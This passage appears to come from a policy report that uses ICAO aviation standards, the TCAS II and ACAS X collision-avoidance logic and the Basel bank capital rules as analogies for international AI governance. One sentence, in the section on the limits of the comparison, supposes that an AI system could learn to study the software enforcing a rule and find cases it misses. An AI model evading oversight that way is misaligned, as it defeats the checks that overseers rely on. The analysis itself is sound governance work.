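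Other articles put states that depart from the standards at a disadvantage, whichever side is right. Article 33 requires states to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences, provided that these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Under Article 39, an aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must have this noted on its certificate. Article 40 bars it from international flights unless the state it is entering gives permission. Albisinni concludes that the standards are more than optional guidance, even though they are not formally part of the convention.

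A government can thus adopt lower standards at home and find that its airlines cannot fly abroad. ICAO does not ground airlines itself, but other governments are supposed to check them. In a resolution in ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025), the Assembly urged states to make sure that every foreign airline that flies to their territory receives adequate oversight from its own government, and to act if necessary. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans, and the United States rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards.

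### Differences that states do not report

The opt-out works as intended only if states use it openly. If a state says nothing, others tend to assume that it complies, but it may not have checked whether it does.

The best evidence on this dates from 2013, when the Council told the Assembly in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* that the reporting of differences was "far from satisfactory". Audits had found that most of the states that failed to report had no effective procedure for comparing their rules with ICAO's. Slightly over half of the audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Governments also struggled with the number of amendments and with translating them into languages ICAO does not work in.

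ICAO contributed to the problem by publishing the reported differences late. They appeared in paper supplements, in some instances an average of 22 months after the amendment had begun to apply, and the longest delay was 45 months. The Council acknowledged that such delays may have discouraged states from reporting at all. ICAO has since encouraged states to file electronically, which should help with the delays but does not address the shortage of lawyers at small aviation authorities.

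None of this shows how many differences go unreported. Counting them would require comparing each country's regulations and practice with thousands of provisions. A rise in the number of reports is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that more states are departing from the standards or that more are admitting it. The Council attributed most failures to report to weak administration. That seems right for many countries, but a government that knows it falls short also has a reason to keep quiet, because a notice shows foreign regulators where to look.

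### What the audit score measures

ICAO supplements states' own reports with audits. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme sends auditors to examine national aviation authorities and has collected data on 187 states since 1999. The convention does not mention audits; the Council based the programme on its power to report infractions to the member states.

ICAO auditors work through a list of questions about whether a state has the necessary laws, regulations, inspectors, technical expertise and supervision. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the share of applicable questions on which the auditors find it satisfactory. The world average reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

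The average therefore measures how well governments are equipped to supervise aviation. It does not mean that states follow 69 percent of ICAO's standards, or that 69 percent of airlines are safe. The weakest areas worldwide are resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified technical staff and carrying out regular inspections. These are expensive, whereas a government can copy a model regulation at little cost.

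Some of the scores are also old. The programme carried out 20 activities in 2025 and postponed seven, according to its newsletter, *Insight* (2026). At that rate, covering every member would take almost ten years, even if each activity were a full audit of a different country. The official in charge said in July 2026 that ICAO needed to explore time limits on old results, but it had not set any. Auditors identified 2,862 shortcomings in 2025 and closed 985.

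Flying is nevertheless very safe. Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal. Deaths rose to 387 from 296 in 2024 because one crash killed 260 people. With so few fatal accidents, the yearly death toll is a poor measure of whether a country's oversight is improving, which is a good reason to audit regulators instead of waiting for crashes.

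### Aircraft tracking after flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Searchers did not know where it had come down, and governments wanted to ensure that no airliner could vanish again. They had a strong motive to act quickly and faced no organized opposition to the goal, so the case gives a fair idea of how fast ICAO can move.

One of the two main standards that followed the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the ocean. The Council adopted it in November 2015, 20 months after the loss, and it applied from 8 November 2018. Many long-haul aircraft already had suitable equipment.

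In March 2016 the Council adopted a more demanding standard, which required new aircraft weighing more than 27 tonnes to transmit their position at least once a minute when in distress, without any action by the crew. The standard was due to apply from 1 January 2021, but ICAO postponed it to 1 January 2023 and then to 1 January 2025. It covers aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate in 2024 or later. The rule began to apply almost eleven years after the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and it still does not cover the older aircraft that make up most of the world's fleet.

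Agreeing on the text took only two of those years. In a 2022 working paper submitted to ICAO, the United States said the deadlines for several standards, including distress tracking, had been unachievable worldwide from the outset. Manufacturers had to design and install new equipment, regulators had to write their own requirements, and someone had to build a shared database for the positions. The pandemic then disrupted supply chains. Later deadlines benefit Boeing, an American company, but the US explanation fits the facts, since the 15-minute rule, which needed little new equipment, kept its original deadline.

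The American paper suggested mapping such dependencies before setting a deadline, splitting a large standard into parts with different dates, and issuing some provisions as recommended practices until they are ready to become standards. Any of these would have made the timetable more realistic. It is less clear that they would have put the equipment on aircraft sooner, since a firm deadline also gives manufacturers a reason to start work.

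### The carbon dioxide standard as a test of capture

ICAO's standard for the carbon dioxide emissions of new aircraft is a harder case, because the companies it regulates had less reason to want it. The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, which reports directly to the Council, drafted the standard. Its members are experts nominated by governments, and its observers include the aircraft manufacturers' international association and a coalition of environmental groups. The manufacturers took part in the technical work and supplied much of the performance data for their aircraft.

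The committee agreed on the standard in February 2016 and the Council adopted it in March 2017. It limits fuel use in cruising flight and allows heavier aircraft to use more. It applied to most new designs from 2020 and began to affect existing designs in 2023. From 2028, manufacturers may not build aircraft that exceed the limit unless a regulator exempts them.

The critics' main evidence is that the limit requires little improvement. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that favours stricter rules, calculated in 2016 that new aircraft in 2028 would have to burn on average about 4 percent less fuel in cruise than those delivered in 2015. It expected market forces alone to bring an improvement of more than 10 percent. The group later found that by 2019 the average new aircraft already did better than the 2028 limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which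 adopted matching rules at the end of 2020, did not expect them to reduce emissions.

Defenders of the standard reply that the committee did what governments had asked, which was to propose measures that are technically feasible, economically reasonable and good for the environment. The committee considered only technology that manufacturers had already shown to work, because a limit based on an engine that never appeared could stop production or tempt a company to certify something before it was ready. Even an easy limit ends production of the least efficient designs and prevents backsliding. It also gives regulators a common test with a limit they can tighten later. In 2025 the committee recommended stricter limits for future designs.

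The critics are convincing that the rule is weak, since regulators do not expect it to change emissions. It is harder to show that manufacturers caused this. Governments insisted on proven technology, and several of the most influential ones have large aircraft industries to protect. A manufacturer does not have to capture the committee if its own government already wants a cautious rule. The committee also does much of its work in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell which limits the industry's data ruled out and which ones governments did not want.

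Comparing the carbon dioxide standard with safety standards is probably more useful than judging this committee. An airline that crashes an aircraft loses customers, and the manufacturer may lose orders, so both have reasons to want good safety rules. The damage from carbon dioxide falls mostly on people who are not party to the sale. Expert panels with many industry members can work well when the industry itself suffers from failures and still produce a weak rule when the harm falls mostly on others.

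### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers also have some interest in safety, since customers dislike unreliable products. But the worst feared harms from AI would fall largely on outsiders, and a company may think that slowing down would help a rival. In this respect, AI's risks resemble aircraft emissions more than crashes. Governments would therefore have less reason than aviation ministries to trust a panel drawn mainly from the industry.

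Aviation also learns unusually well from its failures. Crashes are hard to hide, and when an aircraft registered in one member state crashes in another, Annex 13 requires the state where it crashed to investigate, protect the wreckage, and share evidence with the other states involved. If the accident happens outside any state's territory, the state of registration investigates. Investigations aim to prevent further accidents and not to assign blame, which makes people more willing to talk. Many of ICAO's proposals for new standards start from the investigators' recommendations.

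An AI failure can happen inside a company's computers, with the only records in the company's hands, so outsiders may not learn of it. Even when the harm is public, it can be hard to establish whether the model, the user or some other software caused it. States could agree on a duty to report and investigate serious AI incidents, and Annex 13 would be a sensible starting point. They would have to create this duty deliberately, because AI failures, unlike plane crashes, don't leave wreckage that alerts the authorities.

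The incentive to comply is the hardest part of ICAO's system to reproduce for AI. States can refuse to let foreign aircraft land, and nearly every country wants international flights, so even a government that cares little about ICAO has a reason to keep its certificates acceptable abroad. An AI service can reach foreign users over the internet, and a model that anyone can download can cross borders without permission. Some proposals would create a similar incentive by certifying whole jurisdictions and restricting trade in chips or AI products with uncertified ones. That could work on countries that need to import the technology. The United States and China would lose less by staying outside, because they have large home markets and make much of the technology themselves.

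## Collision-avoidance software in airliners, an international rule that a machine carries out

The collision-avoidance computer that ICAO requires in airliners is close to a self-enforcing rule. It instructs the pilots to climb or descend within seconds, without input from a controller.

The usual version is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II). About 30,000 aircraft carry such equipment, according to Suchy's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024).

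### From a radio reply to an instruction to climb

The computer sends radio queries to nearby aircraft about once a second as they get close. Their transponders, the devices that also answer ground radar, reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies give the closing speed. The computer then estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest:

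time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Suppose two airliners at cruising altitude are closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second. The computer announces "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain, at a distance of 9.6 nautical miles. It issues an instruction at 35 seconds, or 7 nautical miles, unless the aircraft will pass at safely different heights. Near the ground it waits until as few as 15 seconds remain, because aircraft fly closer together there and an earlier warning would cause too many false alarms.

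To choose a direction, the computer simulates a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.

If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the first computer to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, so the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This tie-break is arbitrary and works only if every manufacturer uses the same one, which is a good reason to have an international standard.

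The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), led the development of the system. In its booklet on TCAS II, the FAA reports that safety studies projected a reduction in near-collisions of more than 90 percent. The studies also found that the system would cause a few near-collisions that would not otherwise have happened, which states that require TCAS II accept in return for the overall reduction.

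### Who wrote the logic

After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress required TCAS II on larger passenger aircraft. The law also covered foreign aircraft in American airspace, so many long-haul airlines had to install the system before their own governments required it. Europe approved a requirement in 1995. A collision between a Saudi and a Kazakh aircraft the following year helped persuade ICAO to make the system mandatory worldwide from 2003. Annex 6, on aircraft operations, requires aircraft to carry it, and Annex 10, on communications, sets the technical requirements.

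The detailed logic came from RTCA rather than ICAO. RTCA is an American standards association whose committees include industry and government experts. It published its first TCAS II specification in 1989 and revised it in 1993, 1997 and 2008. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes an equivalent text. Annex 10 contains many requirements of its own but refers readers to these documents for details. It also states that equipment built to the current specifications meets the ICAO standard, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022).

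Regulators and airlines tested the logic in millions of simulated encounters and on scheduled flights. They also adapted it to what pilots would accept, because pilots had ignored most instructions to switch from climbing to descending or the reverse. Version 7.0 therefore often begins with an instruction to climb or descend more slowly, and issues a stronger one only if that fails.

### The Überlingen collision

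On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich responsible for both was busy with a late arrival on another screen while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning. It had also disabled the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

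Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to. Seven seconds later, TCAS II told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system said to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller, who could not see the software's instructions, repeated his order. He also said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but he did not notice the message. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

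The aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the software. They would probably also have missed if both crews had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended. The danger arose because one crew obeyed and the other did not.

Both crews had followed their training, according to the FAA's study of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding collisions. FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedures gave the controller priority while European procedures gave it to the software. ICAO had circulated training guidance in 1997 that favoured the software, but although states had agreed on the system, ICAO's binding rules did not settle whether pilots had to obey it. Germany's BFU concluded in its *Investigation Report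 AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that ICAO's regulations on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

ICAO could have learned this from an earlier case. In January 2001 a Japanese Boeing 747 with 427 people on board descended on a controller's mistaken order while its software displayed an instruction to climb. The other airliner was also descending, as its own software instructed, and the two planes nearly collided. Japan's accident report was dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

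### A letter in two months, new software in fourteen years

On 30 August 2002, ICAO sent its members a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), asking them to make sure that pilots followed the software even when a controller's instructions conflicted with it. The letter mainly drew attention to existing provisions and created no new standard. ICAO later wrote the software's priority over controllers into its flight procedures. Pilots may still refuse the software's instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. A paper for an ICAO conference reported that airlines and manufacturers in former Soviet states were already revising their manuals.

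Some specialists doubted that pilots should always obey the system. Ladkin (2002), in *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02*, pointed out that it cannot resolve certain conflicts among three aircraft. He argued that a simple mistake could have put the Tupolev's crew in a situation where it was rational to disobey. For instance, a pilot who believes there is a third aircraft might reasonably distrust an instruction based on only one other aircraft. A rule of always obeying is occasionally wrong, but it is probably safer than leaving each crew to judge, because pilots have only seconds to decide and cannot know what the other crew will do unless both follow the same rule.

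Version 7.0 of the software also had a fault. It could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but it often failed to do so when one pilot disobeyed and both aircraft ended up climbing or descending together. At Überlingen, it instructed the Boeing to descend faster instead. Version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following the instruction and, if not, stops assuming that it is. It can then detect that both aircraft are climbing or descending together and reverse the instructions, for example by directing an aircraft that is descending as instructed to climb.

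The new version also replaced the spoken phrase "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old phrase by climbing or descending faster, when it always meant to climb or descend more slowly.

The European Union set earlier deadlines than ICAO, as EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains. *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* gives ICAO's dates.

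| Step | Date | Time since the collision |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's letter on obeying the software | 30 August 2002 | 2 months |
| RTCA specification for version 7.1 | June 2008 | almost 6 years |
| Amendment to ICAO's Annex 10 published | October 2010 | 8 years 3 months |
| EU deadline for new aircraft | 1 March 2012 | 9 years 8 months |
| ICAO deadline for new installations | 1 January 2014 | 11 years 6 months |
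| EU deadline for existing aircraft | 1 December 2015 | 13 years 5 months |
| ICAO deadline for all units | 1 January 2017 | 14 years 6 months |

Full adoption was therefore due fourteen and a half years after the accident. Engineers took almost six years to diagnose the fault and to write and test the correction. ICAO's amendment took another two, and airlines then had more than six to install it.

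European officials knew that the delay carried a risk. EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared the risk of collision under fifteen possible timetables, including one in which most airlines waited until the last few months. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also put pressure on foreign airlines by warning that it might not authorize flights by aircraft without the new version.

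Some aircraft may not have been updated even by 2017. The FAA expected older versions to stay in use for the foreseeable future wherever regulators allowed them.

### ACAS X, a rule computed by optimization

The FAA has since developed a successor called ACAS X. Its designers described how aircraft tend to move, how pilots respond and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation, so the designers did not have to write the rules for climbing and descending by hand. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that the result is a set of large numeric tables. In flight, the system looks up its situation in them.

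The calculation treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. The expected cost of giving advice *a* in situation *s* is:

Q(*s*, *a*) = C(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min Q(*s′*, *a′*)

C is the immediate cost, such as the disruption from an alert. P is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advice available there. The sum covers every situation that could follow. The computer can fill in the whole table by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest.

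The costs are technical parameters that contain a judgment about risk. In an invented example, designers give a near-collision a cost of 1,000 and an alert a cost of 1. The system then issues an alert if doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than one in a thousand. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 10, the reduction must exceed one in a hundred. The right ratio depends partly on how many false alarms pilots will tolerate before they stop trusting the system, so physics alone does not determine it.

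### What the verification found

Testers have used machine learning to search for failures in ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that learned, by running simulations of prototypes, to find the most likely sequences of events that lead to a failure. The study found ACAS X considerably safer than TCAS overall, though such a search cannot prove that no failures remain.

Formal verification attempts such a proof by applying mathematical logic to a model of the system. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) summarizes the main result for ACAS X. Researchers first defined the situations in which a piece of advice is enough on its own to keep the aircraft apart. They then proved that if an encounter starts in such a situation and the system gives only advice that meets this test, the aircraft will not collide, however long the encounter lasts. The proof depends on assumptions,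 including how quickly the pilot reacts.

The theorem does not prove that the actual tables always give such advice. When the researchers compared it with an early version of the tables, they found cases where the two conflicted. Those cases needed investigation but did not necessarily lead to collisions, because the real system can correct its advice later, and the theorem's test does not rely on such corrections.

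The 2019 paper on neural networks studied networks that approximate tables of this kind, using two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. Its method calculates a set that includes every position the aircraft could reach, then checks whether any of them would be a near-collision. The method verified both systems, again on the assumption that the aircraft move as the model predicts. Most such guarantees would not cover a Tupolev that descends when told to climb.

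### Approving a rule that few delegates can read

RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In April 2020, ICAO asked its members to comment on the necessary changes to Annex 10, and 51 states replied, about a quarter of its membership. Most comments were supportive. The Council adopted the amendment in March 2022, and it applied from that November. The amendment permits ACAS X as an alternative to version 7.1 and does not require any airline to buy it.

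Few of the officials who approved the amendment could have checked the ACAS X tables themselves. Version 7.1 was also hard to read, but a patient engineer could trace why it selected a climb. Each entry in the ACAS X tables reflects penalties and probabilities that the designers chose, and an engineer can't tell from the entry alone whether those choices were sensible.

Governments can still judge such a rule by its results. ICAO told them that ACAS X would cut the probability of a near-collision by about 20 percent compared with version 7.1, with fewer unnecessary alerts. That estimate is more useful for a decision than a printout of the tables, but it depends on the simulation behind it. A country whose traffic differs from the simulated traffic would have good reason to ask for tests on its own data. Approval is reasonable if independent experts can run such tests and governments can see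 what penalties the designers assigned to different outcomes. Without that access, states are largely trusting the FAA and the committees.

### Limits of the comparison

On most aircraft, when TCAS II issues an instruction, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. The pilot can refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. An AI system that blocked a forbidden computation by itself would give no one that chance to refuse.

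The software's task is also narrow. It measures a few quantities, gives only vertical instructions and is designed to prevent collisions, which everybody recognizes as failures. People disagree much more about what counts as a dangerous use of AI, and a computer cannot detect one with a measurement as simple as timing a radio reply.

Finally, the pilots of other aircraft do not try to defeat the logic. They may make mistakes or disobey, but they also want to avoid a collision, so engineers can learn a good deal about future encounters from past ones. A developer who wanted to evade an AI rule, or an AI system that had learned to do so, could study the software that carried out the rule and look for cases it missed. Taking fourteen years to correct a known fault would then be far too slow.

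## Bank capital standards at the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee has even less formal power than ICAO. No treaty created it, it cannot outvote a member, and it does not examine banks. Yet most countries have enacted at least some of its capital rules, in large part because the officials who agree on the standards also supervise banks at home. They can often put an agreement into effect by issuing a regulation.

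The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, founded the Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left banks abroad with unpaid claims. The Committee's first capital standard, now called Basel I, followed in 1988. It owed a good deal to pressure from American and British regulators, who had agreed on a common capital test in January 1987. Japanese banks, which were expanding abroad with little capital, faced the prospect of having to pass that test in New York and London, so Japan's regulators had good reason to prefer a standard they had helped to write.

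### How the members reach agreement

In March 2025 the Committee had 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Committee's own progress reports list 27 jurisdictions. The United States has four seats, for the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other regulators. Emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil joined only in 2009, so they had no seat when the Committee negotiated its first two capital standards.

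Specialists from the member institutions draft the text in working groups. A policy group of senior officials manages their work and passes proposals to the full Committee. The central bank governors and heads of supervision then endorse the final standard. The experts who draft a standard therefore often work for the same institutions as the officials who approve it. At ICAO, by contrast, panel members are supposed to give their own professional opinion.

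The Committee publishes its proposals for comment. Between 2011 and 2019 it issued 13 consultation papers on the last part of Basel III, its current set of standards, and received about 750 letters, roughly 18 percent of them from the United States. The Committee also asks banks to supply data voluntarily so its analysts can calculate how much capital each bank would need under a proposal.

Members decide by consensus at every level, without voting. If they cannot agree, they sometimes write alternatives into the standard and let each country choose. American law, for example, prohibits regulators from using credit agencies' ratings to set capital requirements, so the Committee added a method that works without ratings. Members could not agree on how to treat government debt, so they left the old rules in place. Consensus gives every member a veto over the text, but it does not oblige a member's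 legislature, or the next head of its central bank, to follow the standard.

### What a capital ratio measures

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. If borrowers default, the losses reduce the bank's capital before they reach depositors. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which count a safe asset for less than a risky one:

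capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Take a bank with $1 billion in assets and the weights that Basel I used:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $300 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Company loans | $500 million | 100% | $500 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $650 million |

Basel I required capital of at least 8 percent of the risk-weighted total, or $52 million in this example. The bank could borrow the other $948 million.

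The weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a profitable multinational needed as much capital as a loan to a failing restaurant, although it earned less interest. Banks therefore had a reason to sell their safest company loans and keep the riskier ones.

### Basel II and the banks' own models

The Committee responded with Basel II, published in 2004. Most banks would use a revised table of weights. With their supervisor's approval, large banks could instead use their own statistical models to estimate the risk of their loans.

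The Committee kept control of the formula into which the banks put their estimates. For a company loan, the capital required per dollar lent is:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term that begins with N gives the default rate in a year so bad that it is expected only once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from interest and provisions.

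Suppose a bank estimates that a loan has a 1 percent chance of default and expects to lose 45 percent of the loan if it does. In the formula's bad year, 14 percent of such loans default. Subtracting the ordinary 1 percent and multiplying by 45 percent gives a loss of about 5.9 percent. For a loan of two and a half years, the adjustment for loan length raises this to 7.4 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates.

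| Bank's estimate of yearly default risk | Default rate in the bad year | Capital for $100 million of loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 16.9% | $8.4 million |
| 1.0% | 14.0% | $7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | $4.0 million |

(The table leaves out Basel II's general surcharge of 6 percent.) A bank that halves its estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent can hold a quarter less capital against the same loans.

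A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. If 200 borrowers each have a true default risk of 1 percent a year, an average of two will default each year. But even if defaults were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance of one default or none in a given year, which is consistent with a risk of 0.5 percent. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a supervisor can learn little about default rates in a recession from several good years.

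### Whether banks used the freedom

The best-known evidence comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), which used detailed records of German banks' loans to companies. Banks that adopted models after 2007 moved their loans over in stages, so a bank could have some loans under its model while others were still under the standard weights. The researchers could compare these two groups of loans within a bank, and could also compare loans that different banks had made to the same company.

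Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than the other loans but defaulted more often and lost more money. If the true default risk is 1.5 percent and the bank reports 0.5 percent, the formula requires about a third less capital than it should.

The financial crisis explains some of the forecasting error, since few models in 2007 predicted the recession that followed. It does not easily explain why loans made under the models did worse than comparable loans made outside them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models. This suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk that the reported estimates left out, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

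In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. These banks gain the most from a low estimate, so the pattern is roughly what one would expect if banks were deliberately understating the risk.

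The Committee's own tests were more favourable. In 2013 it published the results of a test in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical borrowers. For most of the banks, the differences in judgment would have moved a capital ratio of 10 percent by less than one percentage point, though for outliers the effect was as large as two points. The Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned. The models therefore contained useful information, but a test on hypothetical borrowers cannot show whether all the banks were too optimistic.

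### The dispute over capture

Large banks had wanted to use their own models and stood to gain from doing so. When American regulators tested the new rules on 26 banks, they found the banks' minimum required capital would fall by about 15 percent overall. Political scientists disagree about whether the banks' lobbying produced this result.

In *From failure to failure* (2012), Lall argues that large international banks gained decisive influence by getting involved first. Their main association, the Institute of International Finance, had close contacts with the Committee and could shape proposals while they were still vague. Smaller banks and developing countries learned of the plans only after regulators had made the main choices. On this account, open consultation does little to prevent capture because it starts too late. Lall thinks the same thing happened with Basel III.

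Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, agrees that the banks had wide access to the regulators but finds, from archives and interviews with participants, that this access often did not give them influence. The regulators listened and used the banks' technical information, but refused many of their requests. For instance, large banks wanted to use complete models of their loan books, including their own estimates of how defaults cluster. Basel II did not allow this, and the Committee set the correlation parameter, R, itself.

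Goldbach tried to measure influence by comparing the positions of nine actors with the text of Basel II. Goldbach counted a success when the agreement included something an actor had supported, and a rejection when it left out something the actor wanted or included something the actor had opposed. The table shows the three most active actors.

| Actor | Successes | Rejections | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
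| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The banks lost more often than they won by this count, which weakens the view that they wrote the rules. But the count gives a minor definition the same weight as permission to use internal models, which may have helped the banks more than all their defeats hurt them. A success also does not prove influence, because the regulators may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons, and many of them did think that Basel I was too crude.

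Goldbach concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped the agreement at the same time. International banks and regulators wanted common rules, while politicians and firms within each country wanted rules that favoured their own industry. A group that arrived late could still succeed if it raised enough alarm at home, because its regulator could then delay consensus in Basel. This is hard to reconcile with Lall's emphasis on arriving first.

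It seems fairly well established that Basel II let large banks hold too little capital for the risks they took. The evidence that lobbying caused this is weaker, and Young and Goldbach give good reasons to doubt that the banks controlled the whole agreement. Secrecy makes the question harder to settle. GAO's auditors read nearly 600 internal American documents, but the regulators had them remove statements about American negotiators' positions. The Committee also keeps its discussions confidential. Outsiders can compare the banks' letters with the final text, but usually can't tell why a proposal changed.

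### Basel III and the floor under the models

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Committee raised the amount and quality of capital that banks needed. Basel III, which it agreed on in 2010, also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets. The ratio ignores risk weights, so a bank cannot improve it by reporting lower risk.

The Committee revised its rules on the models in reforms it completed in 2017 and 2019. It limited the estimates banks could use for credit risk and stopped them from using models to set capital for operational risk, which covers events such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. It also set an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

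The bank with $1 billion in assets shows how the floor works. Suppose its models put the default risk of its company loans at 0.25 percent, which gives a risk weight of about 49 percent, and give its mortgages a weight of 15 percent. Its risk-weighted assets fall from $650 million to $292 million, and an 8 percent requirement falls from $52 million to $23 million. A leverage ratio of 3 percent would raise the requirement to $30 million. The output floor sets risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of $650 million, or $471 million, and so requires about $38 million. (Real requirements are higher, because Basel III adds buffers to the 8 percent.)

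The bank can still save $14 million by using its models, but more optimistic estimates will not save it more. Critics of the floor, including many European banks, object that it also penalizes a bank whose loans really are safe. Such a bank might respond by taking more risk, which was the problem with Basel I. Supervisors accepted this drawback because they could not reliably tell a bank with safe loans from one with optimistic estimates. No theory of banking yields exactly 72.5 percent, and the figure is best understood as a compromise between countries whose banks relied on models to different degrees.

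### Enactment and peer review

Since 2012 the Committee has checked whether members enact the standards they agreed to. Teams from other members compare a country's regulations with the standards, and the Committee publishes a grade from compliant to non-compliant. The process exposes gaps that a government would rather not publicize, but a poor grade carries no penalty.

In 2014 reviewers graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it exempted banks' derivatives with many non-financial companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption when it revised its rules ten years later. A published grade seems to have little effect when a legislature made the exception deliberately, though it can embarrass a supervisor.

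Peer review can also change the standard. In November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) approved two reports on the United Kingdom, including one on the rule that banks must finance long-term assets from stable sources. Reviews had found that several members departed from this rule in the same places, so the Committee decided to re-examine those parts. This is sensible if the shared departures result from a drafting mistake, but it rewards members for ignoring the rule if they simply found those parts inconvenient.

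Most members have enacted the last part of Basel III, but later than the original start date of January 2022. By the end of September 2025, the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions (Basel Committee 2025). Some are phasing the floor in, and the EU will not reach the full 72.5 percent until 2030. *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (Basel Committee 2026) reports that the members that had not yet enacted all the reforms had communicated their plans.

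### The United States and the last part of Basel III

The United States is the most important member that has not enacted these reforms. This is odd because American officials helped write them. According to GAO, one of their two main aims was to bring foreign banks' rules closer to those American banks already faced.

American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by 16 percent. Banks campaigned against it, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a milder version that would have increased requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither became law. In December 2025, after a change of administration, nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily,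 according to the committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025).

The regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal in March 2026 and issued a new one. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets now calculate their capital twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models. The new proposal would replace both calculations with a single standardized method, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that the proposal would lower capital requirements by about 5 percent.

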